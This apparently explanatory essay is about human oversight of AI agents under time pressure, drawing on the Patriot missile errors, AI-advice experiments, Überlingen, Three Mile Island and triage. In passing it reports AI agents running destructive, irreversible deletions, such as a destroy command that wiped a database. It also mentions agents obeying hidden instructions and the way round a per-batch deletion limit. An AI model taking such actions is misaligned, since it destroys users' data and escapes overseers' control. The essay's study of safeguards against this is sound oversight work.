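The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened protected areas. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

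Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, so Patriot destroyed roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 missions. The error rate per flight was tiny, but friendly aircraft made up 18% of the targets Patriot engaged because almost everything in the sky was friendly.

The board traced the errors to several failures. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, and batteries often had little contact with other units that could have told them what was in the air. The batteries also used a largely automatic procedure that suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

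Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much, but he doubts that giving them more control is enough. Crews have to learn from experience when they can rely on the software and when they need to check it more closely. He criticises the Army for training them in fixed drills and recommends difficult, ambiguous cases instead. After the accidents, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it didn't make the training much longer, and Hawley reports that crews still made the same kinds of mistake when tests departed from the script.

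### From firing unless vetoed to holding unless authorised

After the second accident, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The new default protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could hit before crews received permission to fire. In Hawley's view, the change effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles needed intercepting, which he attributes to luck, so the slower rule was never tested against a real attack.

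Suppose the rule had applied from the start. The Air Force might have refused both mistaken shots but given permission in time for only three of the nine missiles. That would have saved two aircraft and three lives, but six missiles would have landed. Counting only lives, the slower rule would have been worse if those six missiles had killed more than three people between them.

The choice also depends on how fast the threat moves. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes rules that let crews respond rapidly to ballistic missiles but treat aircraft and cruise missiles differently because they move more slowly. These rules depend on the crew being able to tell the types apart. The software had classified the Tornado and the false track near the F-18 as different kinds of missile, so in both cases a faster rule for missiles would have applied to the wrong target.

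On the hospital's network, the overseer could let the agent disconnect an office laptop unless someone vetoes it, because the laptop is easy to reconnect. The server that runs the patient monitors should stay connected unless someone authorises the agent to disconnect it. Someone must then be available to answer quickly, because a real attack could spread while the agent waits.

### Deciding whether to stop and think

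Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, describe how people can check a first impression without analysing every decision. Their method adds a critical step to the recognition-primed decisions that fire commanders make. It starts with three questions:

1. Can I afford to delay?
2. Would a mistake be costly?
3. Is the situation unusual?

If the answer to any of these is no, the person acts on the first impression. If all three are yes, they treat that impression as a story and look for gaps in it, evidence that conflicts with it, and assumptions that may be unreliable. They then seek the missing information or change the story. When waiting longer becomes too dangerous, they act on the best story they have.

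At 06:50, the crew of the Vincennes still had time to question whether the aircraft was an F-14, because it was 34 miles away. A mistake could kill hundreds of people or sink the ship, and it was at least odd for a fighter to send an ordinary transponder code while climbing along an airliner's route. The identification rested on one code that had appeared briefly, and the steady climb was hard to reconcile with an attack. Someone could have checked the code and the climb in seconds. By 06:54, the captain believed he could wait no longer.

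The Tornado is a harder case. With a missile apparently a minute away, the crew would probably have answered no to the first question and fired. The method can't help when the mistaken identification itself makes delay seem too dangerous. Safety then depends on preparation, such as narrower classification criteria and working transponders.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with naval decisions, but these examples don't measure how often it prevents mistakes. Research by Serfaty in 1993 gives the method some indirect support. Experienced Army planners tended to see a situation as more complex than less experienced planners did. They were also less confident in their solutions and felt they needed more time. This suggests that expertise includes knowing when a first impression needs more work.

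An overseer of agents can usually answer the first two questions by checking the deadline and whether the action is reversible. The third is harder to answer reliably because harmful requests often look routine. Alexey Grigorev, for example, would probably have said that nothing about the destroy command was unusual. For an irreversible action, it is safer to skip the third question and look for gaps whenever there is time.

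## Pathologists taking AI advice against the clock

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to believe the software. We can't know whether they would have chosen differently without the deadline, but an experiment can compare decisions made with and without time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology experts judge the same images with and without AI advice, some of them against a countdown.

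The experts looked at pictures of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists usually do this by eye because counting takes too long. An accurate estimate is hard to make, partly because tumour cells can be much larger than the surrounding immune cells and so fill more of the picture than their number suggests. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that should have guided treatment.

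Twenty-five pathologists, two trainees and one other member of a pathology staff completed the study. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit each. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

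### How far the experts moved

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by comparing, for each image, the expert's unaided estimate (I), the AI's prediction (A) and the expert's final estimate with the AI (F).

Reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A score of 0 means the expert kept their original estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. An expert who estimated 20% before seeing the AI's estimate of 40%, then settled on 30%, would score 0.5.

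Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large). In practice the change is small. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, the countdown would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. Such a shift matters only near a cut-off. If the AI had estimated 30%, the final answer would move from 24.8% to 25.4%, and the sample would seem to have enough tumour cells for the test.

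Some of the measured reliance may be ordinary variation, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. An expert who ignored the AI's 40% but happened to say 25% the second time would still score 0.25. No group repeated the task without AI, so the study can't separate this variation from the AI's influence. A countdown probably makes estimates less steady, which could raise the score even if people trusted the AI no more than before. A second analysis put the weight of the AI's prediction at 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, but unsteady first estimates could explain part of that rise too.

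### Right answers changed to wrong ones

In 38 of 560 judgements (about 7%), an expert switched from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction was. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, with 19 cases in each half. In another 29 judgements, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

The 7% understates the danger of wrong advice, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the expert was initially right and the AI wrong in, say, a quarter of the judgements, then experts gave up a correct answer in 38 of those 140 cases, or 27%.

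The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. These drops are far larger than any effect the countdown had on the pathologists.

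When pathologists changed a right answer to a wrong one, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe. But they ran no significance test on these 38 cases, and the errors varied so widely that the gap could easily be due to chance.

The AI helped overall. Without the countdown, the experts' average error was 13.6 points alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it was 15.3 alone and 12.2 with the AI. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the experts always did the AI round second.

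Experts were also more confident when using the AI. Each extra point of confidence in an AI-assisted answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.08 more reliance on the AI, a bigger difference than the countdown made. Confidence in the earlier, unaided answer was associated with slightly less reliance, though that result was borderline. Confidence may lead people to follow the AI, or agreeing with the AI may make them more confident.

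### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people resist bad AI advice more when the stakes are higher. In the study, 52 members of the public diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures. One group read that the disease was mild and that they would earn a £1.50 bonus for moderate accuracy. The other group read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 images.

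With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each image but gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Johnson had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. On a narrower measure, how often people kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed, the median was 42% in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.054).

Taking longer seems to have helped only the low-stakes group. In that group, a decision one standard deviation slower than average had about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer. In the high-stakes group, slower decisions had nearly the same odds as average ones. Johnson describes longer deliberation under high stakes as increasingly linked to following wrong advice, but the estimates fit better with extra time not helping than with it doing harm.

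This was one small experiment with no deadline, and it's unclear whether the stakes felt different to the two groups, because both gave the task's importance a median rating of five out of five. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a red warning beside an irreversible command will improve an overseer's decision, even if it makes them look at the command for longer.

### Clinicians who decided before the advice arrived

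Emergency clinicians are used to deciding quickly, and they seem harder to sway. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) played 35 clinicians spoken reports on 12 simulated injured children. The reports lasted about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had another 30 seconds to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support for some cases. For others, a simulated AI system summarized the findings as they came in and, once the report ended, also recommended what to do for half of the cases. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

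The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI. The summary alone didn't significantly improve decisions (p = 0.33), but it also wasn't significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't establish that clinicians need the recommendation.

Clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in a third of the decisions that were due to include one. Those who saw a wrong recommendation switched to a wrong answer in only two of 71 decisions. Correct recommendations led them to correct a wrong answer in 15 of 203. Most had made up their minds by the time the advice came, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using some of the good advice. Every case had a countdown, so the experiment can't show how they would have used the advice with more time.

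Mastrianni and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with less time adjusted less when it was wrong. In the other, people answered first, and those with less time were less willing to change their answer. Together, the results suggest that a deadline may make people hold on to whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's.

### Who should answer first

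If so, the order matters most when time is short. One remedy for overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice. Together, these reduced overreliance compared with explaining the AI's answer, but they helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that such methods also make people follow correct advice less.

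The alternative is to show the AI's answer immediately to save time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of the two under a deadline. The 316 participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules. Some had a timer that suggested a minute per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and otherwise a second-best or wrong one.

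| Order | Timer | Followed second-best or wrong advice | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | No | 41% | 76 |
| AI first | Yes | 59% | 41 |
| Person first | No | 36% | 79 |
| Person first | Yes | 44% | 55 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but followed bad advice more often. Average accuracy was about the same in both orders, so the AI-first group solved more puzzles in 20 minutes. Showing the AI's answer first suits work in which all errors are about equally harmful. An overseer for whom one false approval does as much harm as a thousand false blocks should care more about the 59%.

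An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. Each person worked both with and without a timer, and those who started with it stayed fast after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect. In the larger experiment, people who relied too much on the AI in the first half tended to do so again in the second. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were 55% accurate when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% accurate when they gave their own first. The others gained little from answering first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a team could ask only the people who tend to overrely on the AI to answer before seeing its advice, since that order is slower.

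Newer trials haven't settled the question. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customized GPT-4's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors scored 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with ordinary references. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. It was also 57 seconds faster per case, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so following it was usually wise. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases and were told to put quality before speed, so the trial provides little evidence about urgent decisions.

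Everett and colleagues observe that the AI anchored on the doctor's diagnoses when it was asked second, despite instructions to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. An overseer who wants an independent second opinion from an automated reviewer should therefore withhold their own view until it has answered.

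Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three methods of forcing more thought failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people tend to find the most effective methods frustrating. Overseers who face many prompts may therefore start filling in their first answer carelessly.

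### From reading images to approving actions

The best-supported effect of a deadline is that it worsens people's own judgement. Trainee doctors in *The PERFORM Study* answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one, or 56.5% after adjusting for the timed questions being harder. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, the accuracy of participants without AI fell from 66% to 51%. This effect very probably carries over to judging agents' commands, which take at least as much effort to work out.

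Moderate evidence suggests that deadlines make people rely more on an AI answer they see first. The larger puzzle experiment found a clear effect and the pathology study found a small one, but Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on automation had conflicting results. Nobody has shown that deadlines make experts abandon correct answers more often.

The problem could be worse when approving an action than when estimating a percentage. A pathologist can look at the tissue and form an opinion in ten seconds, but an overseer usually sees the agent's proposal first. The overseer also can't partly approve a deletion, so a slight increase in reliance will leave most decisions unchanged but reverse a few. The AI in these experiments was often wrong, which gave people a reason to stay alert. An overseer who sees one harmful request in a hundred doesn't have that reason.

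The shop's overseer can still answer first, by writing down which orders should be deleted before reading the agent's command, and by deciding before seeing an automated reviewer's verdict. Suppose the reviewer catches 99% of harmful deletions, so it wrongly clears one request in 10,000. If answering first made the overseer 15 percentage points less likely to accept those mistakes, as in the puzzles, it would save an average of 1.50 per request when a harmful deletion costs 100,000. The extra 14 seconds would cost about 0.23 at 60 an hour. For a reversible deletion that costs 1,000, the saving would be only 0.015, so the overseer might as well see the verdict first.

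Even for the irreversible deletion, the gain is small. A needless refusal counts as a loss of 100, so the gain would disappear if answering first led the overseer to block one more harmless request in every 80.

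## Pilots and reactor operators who follow rules without a diagnosis

An overseer may receive two conflicting recommendations within seconds and have no time to find out which is right. Airline pilots face this problem when an air traffic controller and an automatic warning disagree. Pilots now have a rule about which one to obey, so they can act before they know what has gone wrong. Nuclear power stations made a similar change after operators misread an accident and made it worse.

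### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from radar, flight recorders and a warning computer recovered from the wreckage.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals and calculates every second how soon each will be at its closest point. At cruising height, it alerts the crew about 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger remains about 35 seconds before it, the system gives a spoken instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one instruction is to climb and the other is to descend.

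The airliner, a Tupolev, and the cargo aircraft, a Boeing, were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the same controller in Zurich.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alert: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS alert: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The pilot starts down just as TCAS gives the instruction to climb | TCAS gives the instruction to descend |
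| 34 | | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | A copilot points out the TCAS instruction, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS gives the instruction to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS gives the instruction to climb faster, and the copilot points this out | |
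| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Each aircraft lost about 1,100 feet before the collision. Those heights allow a rough estimate of what other combinations would have done.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | A safe vertical distance, according to simulations |
| Stays level | Descends | At least 600 feet apart |
| Descends | Stays level | About 1,100 feet apart |
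| Descends | Descends | Collision |

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew would have been safer even ignoring both and staying level. TCAS's instruction to them to climb meant that the other crew had very likely received one to descend, but the BFU found that the Tupolev's crew did not take this into account.

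The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because the system had no link to the ground. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

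The Tupolev's crew had seen the other aircraft, but at night they could not judge its height or path. The controller also told them it was to their right when it was to their left. The BFU believes they would have obeyed TCAS if he had not spoken first. This fits the evidence that people under a deadline stick with the first answer they get, though one accident can't confirm it.

### The rules before and after

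The rules gave the crew little help. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but another listed obeying controllers and keeping a lookout as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer of TCAS described it as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority.

International guidance was no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction, but put the warning in a mainly technical document. Its operating procedures left captains free to use their "best judgement". European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller disagreed, but it was not legally binding on either airline.

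A similar conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its captain kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other crew descended as TCAS instructed. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time to swerve. The aircraft passed about 135 metres apart, and the sudden manoeuvre injured 100 of the 677 people on the two flights.

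Three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey TCAS instructions, whatever a controller said before, during or after them. According to a summary by OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in flight operations, pilots must now follow the instruction unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as hitting the ground or stalling.

One good reason for such a strict rule is that it coordinates pilots' actions. A pilot who overrules TCAS may fly into the path of another who is obeying it. Overseers can create similar conflicts. Suppose one approves shutting down an old server because its replacement is ready, while another sends all traffic back to it because the replacement has a fault. Each decision makes sense alone, but together they take the service offline.

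TCAS also has a narrow task and good information for it. It only has to increase the vertical distance between aircraft, whatever brought them too close. At Überlingen, it directed the Tupolev to climb because the Tupolev was about 50 feet higher, a difference that no pilot could have seen from seven miles away in the dark.

Extensive testing also supports the rule. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that safety studies confirmed a significant benefit from TCAS and that monitoring of real flights found many cases where it helped. The same studies found that poor pilot responses would seriously reduce the benefit.

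TCAS could reverse its instructions if one crew went the wrong way, but only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Engineers had already developed a modification to the system. In a later simulation, it reversed the instructions and would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed.

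An overseer could similarly always accept an automated reviewer's answer, but only if the same conditions held. Claude Code's reviewer allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and its task is much broader than keeping two aircraft apart. Always accepting its blocks is easier to defend than always accepting its approvals, at least where a needless block does little harm.

### How often pilots comply

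People don't always follow even a clear rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from central and western Europe to examine 1,176 TCAS instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. By the paper's strict method, pilots were following 37.9% correctly after eight seconds and 55.1% after twelve.

The strict method can fail a pilot who does everything right. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS instructs the pilot to descend at 1,500. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to react. After three more seconds at the expected acceleration, the aircraft will be descending at only about 450 feet a minute.

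A second method allows for this. It counted 55.0% of instructions as followed after eight seconds. In another 31.4%, the pilot was moving the right way but too weakly, which brings the total moving the right way to about 86%. OPSGROUP reports that 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method exaggerates this error. By the second method, pilots did the opposite of what they were told in around 5% of instructions to climb or descend.

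Those two instructions, the kind given at Überlingen, had the lowest compliance. Full compliance never exceeded 33%, whichever method Michalski and Drozdowski used. They did not study why. Gaps in training may be one reason, since the *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered some of the rarer and harder instructions only about 30% of the time. Airbus offers functions that help the crew or the autopilot fly the instruction correctly.

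Some crews can't receive TCAS instructions. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% had TCAS set to give alerts without instructions, probably mostly because the crew had selected the wrong setting. Another 1.4% had no working TCAS. An overseer who relies on an automatic check should confirm that it is running.

### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

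A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open, not the valve's actual position.

Emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the system. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water in the reactor, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank with a cushion of steam at the top. Because that level was rising, they thought there was too much water. Their training had stressed that they must not let the tank fill, because they could then lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes of the start of the accident, they had sharply cut the emergency flow.

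The level was rising because of the leak. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge was a valid cue in ordinary conditions, but in this accident its reading rose while the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

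Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, but their reactor was at low power and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, then proposed a rule that operators should not cut back emergency water until the cooling water was safely below its boiling point. The company did not get this advice to Three Mile Island before the accident. With that rule, the operators there could have kept the pumps running without knowing that the valve was open.

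### Procedures that start from symptoms

Emergency procedures at the time generally required operators to identify the accident, such as a broken pipe, and then follow the instructions for it. If they misidentified it, they followed the wrong instructions. If two things failed at once, there might be no procedure for that combination.

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required power stations to improve these procedures. The new ones start from symptoms, such as temperatures and pressures, and protect a few functions that matter in every accident. At plants designed by Westinghouse, another reactor manufacturer, there are six, in order of priority:

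1. Keep the nuclear chain reaction stopped.
2. Cool the core.
3. Keep a way to remove heat from the reactor system.
4. Protect the reactor vessel from cracking.
5. Keep the containment building intact.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the system.

Operators check each safety function by answering yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. If a reading shows a severe threat to a function, they leave the procedure they were following and restore that function first. Before stopping emergency cooling, they must check several readings together, including how far the water is below its boiling point, rather than rely on a high pressurizer level alone.

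Operators still try to find the cause, because they can't repair a leak without knowing where it is. But a mistaken diagnosis is less dangerous when the rules keep water flowing to the core while they look.

### When the procedures did not fit

These procedures are so detailed that operators might need only to read and follow them. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested that idea for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They filmed up to 11 crews at each of two power stations in training simulators, and analysed 38 runs of two kinds of emergency. Each station had its own version of both emergencies.

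One emergency was a leak from the reactor's cooling system into a connected system. In one version, a step required crews to find and isolate the leak but didn't include instructions for doing so. In the other, a suitable procedure existed, but the instructions didn't always lead crews to it. Most crews used diagrams and alarm records to look for the source themselves while continuing with the required steps. Some noticed that they were repeating steps without making progress and found another route through the procedure.

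In the other emergency, the plant lost its normal way of removing heat, and a relief valve on the pressurizer also leaked, much as one did at Three Mile Island. The procedure in use gave no guidance on the leak. Most crews realized that efforts to restore cooling could not explain all the readings, and identified the valve. But two crews who had to decide whether to start a safety system at first attributed the readings to those efforts alone, and chose not to start it.

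In one version, crews restored the water supply to the steam generators. The instructions then sent them back to an earlier procedure with steps that would have cut off the water again. Most crews saw that those steps no longer made sense and skipped them.

Crews found judgement harder when the wording was vague. A caution let them start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most didn't realise that this gave them a choice, and few showed signs of weighing the benefits against the risk of delaying other repairs. Most waited until conditions met a more explicit criterion. An instruction to an overseer to "use caution with large deletions" could fail in the same way, because it doesn't specify what counts as large or what the overseer should do.

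In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10% of the crews, had trouble finding the problem and dealing with it. With no more than 11 crews per scenario, that percentage is imprecise. Roth and colleagues also chose emergencies that would demand difficult thinking, so the study can't show how often procedures fall short in ordinary use. They did not compare crews with and without procedures. Still, the results show that a crew can need judgement even with detailed rules, and that most of these trained crews could exercise it.

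### A rule for agents based on effects

An overseer usually can't tell whether an agent has misunderstood a task, followed instructions hidden in a document or made a simple coding mistake. Any of these can cause the same loss of data. A rule can therefore address the loss directly, so the overseer doesn't have to guess what the agent intended. Some coding tools already enforce such rules as hard blocks.

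The online shop could use the following rule for its live database:

1. Before a deletion runs, a program outside the agent's control counts the records it would remove and adds any that the agent has already deleted that day.
2. If the total is more than 100, the program looks for a copy of those records in storage that the agent cannot change.
3. The program restores a sample from the copy and compares it with the live records.
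4. If the sample matches, the deletion can run. If the copy is missing or faulty, or the program can't tell, the deletion stays blocked.
5. Only the engineer responsible for the database can override the block.

The daily total stops an agent from getting around the limit by deleting 90 records at a time. The test restore matters because a message that a backup has finished, like the light at Three Mile Island, may show only that a command was sent, not that anyone can recover the data.

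When the shop's agent asks to delete the old orders, the program blocks the command because there is no separate copy of them. Suppose it takes six minutes to copy the records to outside storage and test a sample. The deletion can then run before the import starts. If the date column turns out to be wrong, the shop can restore last week's orders when customers complain. Nobody has to work out what the column means within ten minutes, but someone should still do so before the copy expires.

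Such a rule would probably have stopped Alexey Grigorev's destroy command too, because the automatic backups disappeared with the database. But the rule has to apply wherever a deletion can happen. In the accident Railway described, the agent sent its command directly to the hosting company, so a check built only into the coding tool could have missed it.

The rule would miss an agent that overwrites data without deleting it. Suppose the shop asks an agent to tidy customer records, and the agent replaces the delivery address on 4,000 open orders with each customer's billing address. The number of records stays the same, so the program doesn't intervene, and thousands of parcels may go to the wrong place. The shop could extend the rule to cover large changes as well as deletions, but an agent could still do harm in other ways, such as emailing every customer a false refund notice.

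The rule would also stop some harmless deletions. Suppose 50 former customers ask the shop to erase their personal data and the law requires it to comply. The agent prepares to delete their 140 records, including every backup copy. The program blocks the deletion because no copy would remain, even though that is what the customers asked for. The engineer has to check the list and override the block. If the shop exempted all erasure requests, a mistaken deletion labeled as an erasure request would also pass.

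A rule like this can be worth having even if it catches few harmful actions overall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful. Thirty of them would delete records that have no copy, at a cost of 100,000 each, and the other 70 would cost 1,000 each. A rule that stops only those 30 catches 30% of the harmful actions but prevents about 98% of the loss. If it also blocks 200 harmless deletions at a cost of 100 each, those blocks cost 20,000, while the rule saves 3 million. This depends on choosing the right effect to block, because the same rule would save very little if overwritten records caused the most expensive losses.

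The shop also needs to decide what happens when its rules conflict, which the airlines and ICAO failed to do before Überlingen. A privacy rule might require the shop to delete old records that the backup rule requires it to keep. Or the backup rule might block a deletion that would free space when the disk is about to fill up and stop the shop taking new orders. The shop could decide in advance that the overseer should cancel the import first, and call the engineer only if the disk is still filling.

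## Casualty triage and the deliberate acceptance of false alarms

If agents send requests faster than an overseer can check them, someone has to choose which to check first. Ambulance crews and emergency nurses use triage to sort patients by how urgently they need care, before anyone has diagnosed them. Fast sorting produces many mistakes, so designers of triage methods decide in advance which kind of mistake they would rather accept.

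### Sorting patients before diagnosing them

START, short for simple triage and rapid treatment, is the usual American method for accidents with many casualties. A responder works through six steps:

1. Ask everyone who can walk to go to a particular place. They get green tags, for minor injuries.
2. Check whether each remaining person is breathing. If not, open the airway once. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag, for dead, and someone who starts breathing gets a red tag, for immediate treatment.
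3. Give a red tag to anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute.
4. Press a fingernail until it turns pale. Give a red tag if the colour takes more than two seconds to return, which suggests poor circulation.
5. Ask the person to do something simple, such as squeeze a hand. Anyone who can't gets a red tag.
6. Give everyone else a yellow tag, for treatment that can wait.

Suppose a woman in a derailed carriage can't stand on her injured leg. She takes 24 breaths a minute, her fingernail regains its colour in a second, and she squeezes the responder's hand when asked. The responder can give her a yellow tag and move on without knowing whether her leg is broken or whether she is bleeding internally. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz et al., 2008) cites an estimate of about 30 seconds per patient.

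Emergency departments usually have more time. About 94% of American ones use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the nurse four questions:

- **A.** Does the patient need immediate lifesaving treatment? If so, the level is 1.
- **B.** Is the patient likely to get worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
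- **C.** How many types of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, will the patient probably need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
- **D.** Are the patient's vital signs abnormal? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

A man with moderate stomach pain who will probably need blood tests and a scan starts at level 3. If his heart rate is 118 beats a minute, above the adult limit of 100, the nurse considers moving him to level 2.

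### Choosing which mistake to make

Undertriage means ranking a seriously ill or injured patient too low, and overtriage means ranking a patient too high. American trauma services measure both by where ambulances take patients. The targets in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) are that no more than 5% of seriously injured patients go to a hospital without a trauma centre, and no more than 35% of patients with lesser injuries go to a trauma centre.

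The targets are so uneven because undertriage can kill. In one large study, seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. Taking someone there unnecessarily mostly wastes staff time and beds.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people have serious injuries. A service that only just met both targets would take 95 of those 100 to trauma centres, along with 315 people who didn't need to go. More than three quarters of the people it took there would be false alarms.

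In practice, services have tended to miss the undertriage target, which is the more important one. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found overtriage of 12% to 31%, within the limit, but undertriage of 14% to 34%. About half of seriously injured older adults in the United States go to hospitals without trauma centres.

### Accuracy after a train crash and in emergency departments

In April 2002, a freight train hit a commuter train carrying 262 people in Orange County, California. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START Triage Work?*, compared the tags that 148 patients received at the scene with their hospital records. They counted patients as truly red if they had an immediately life-threatening condition, yellow if they otherwise stayed in hospital for at least a day, and green if neither applied. Their counts give this table:

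| Tag at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
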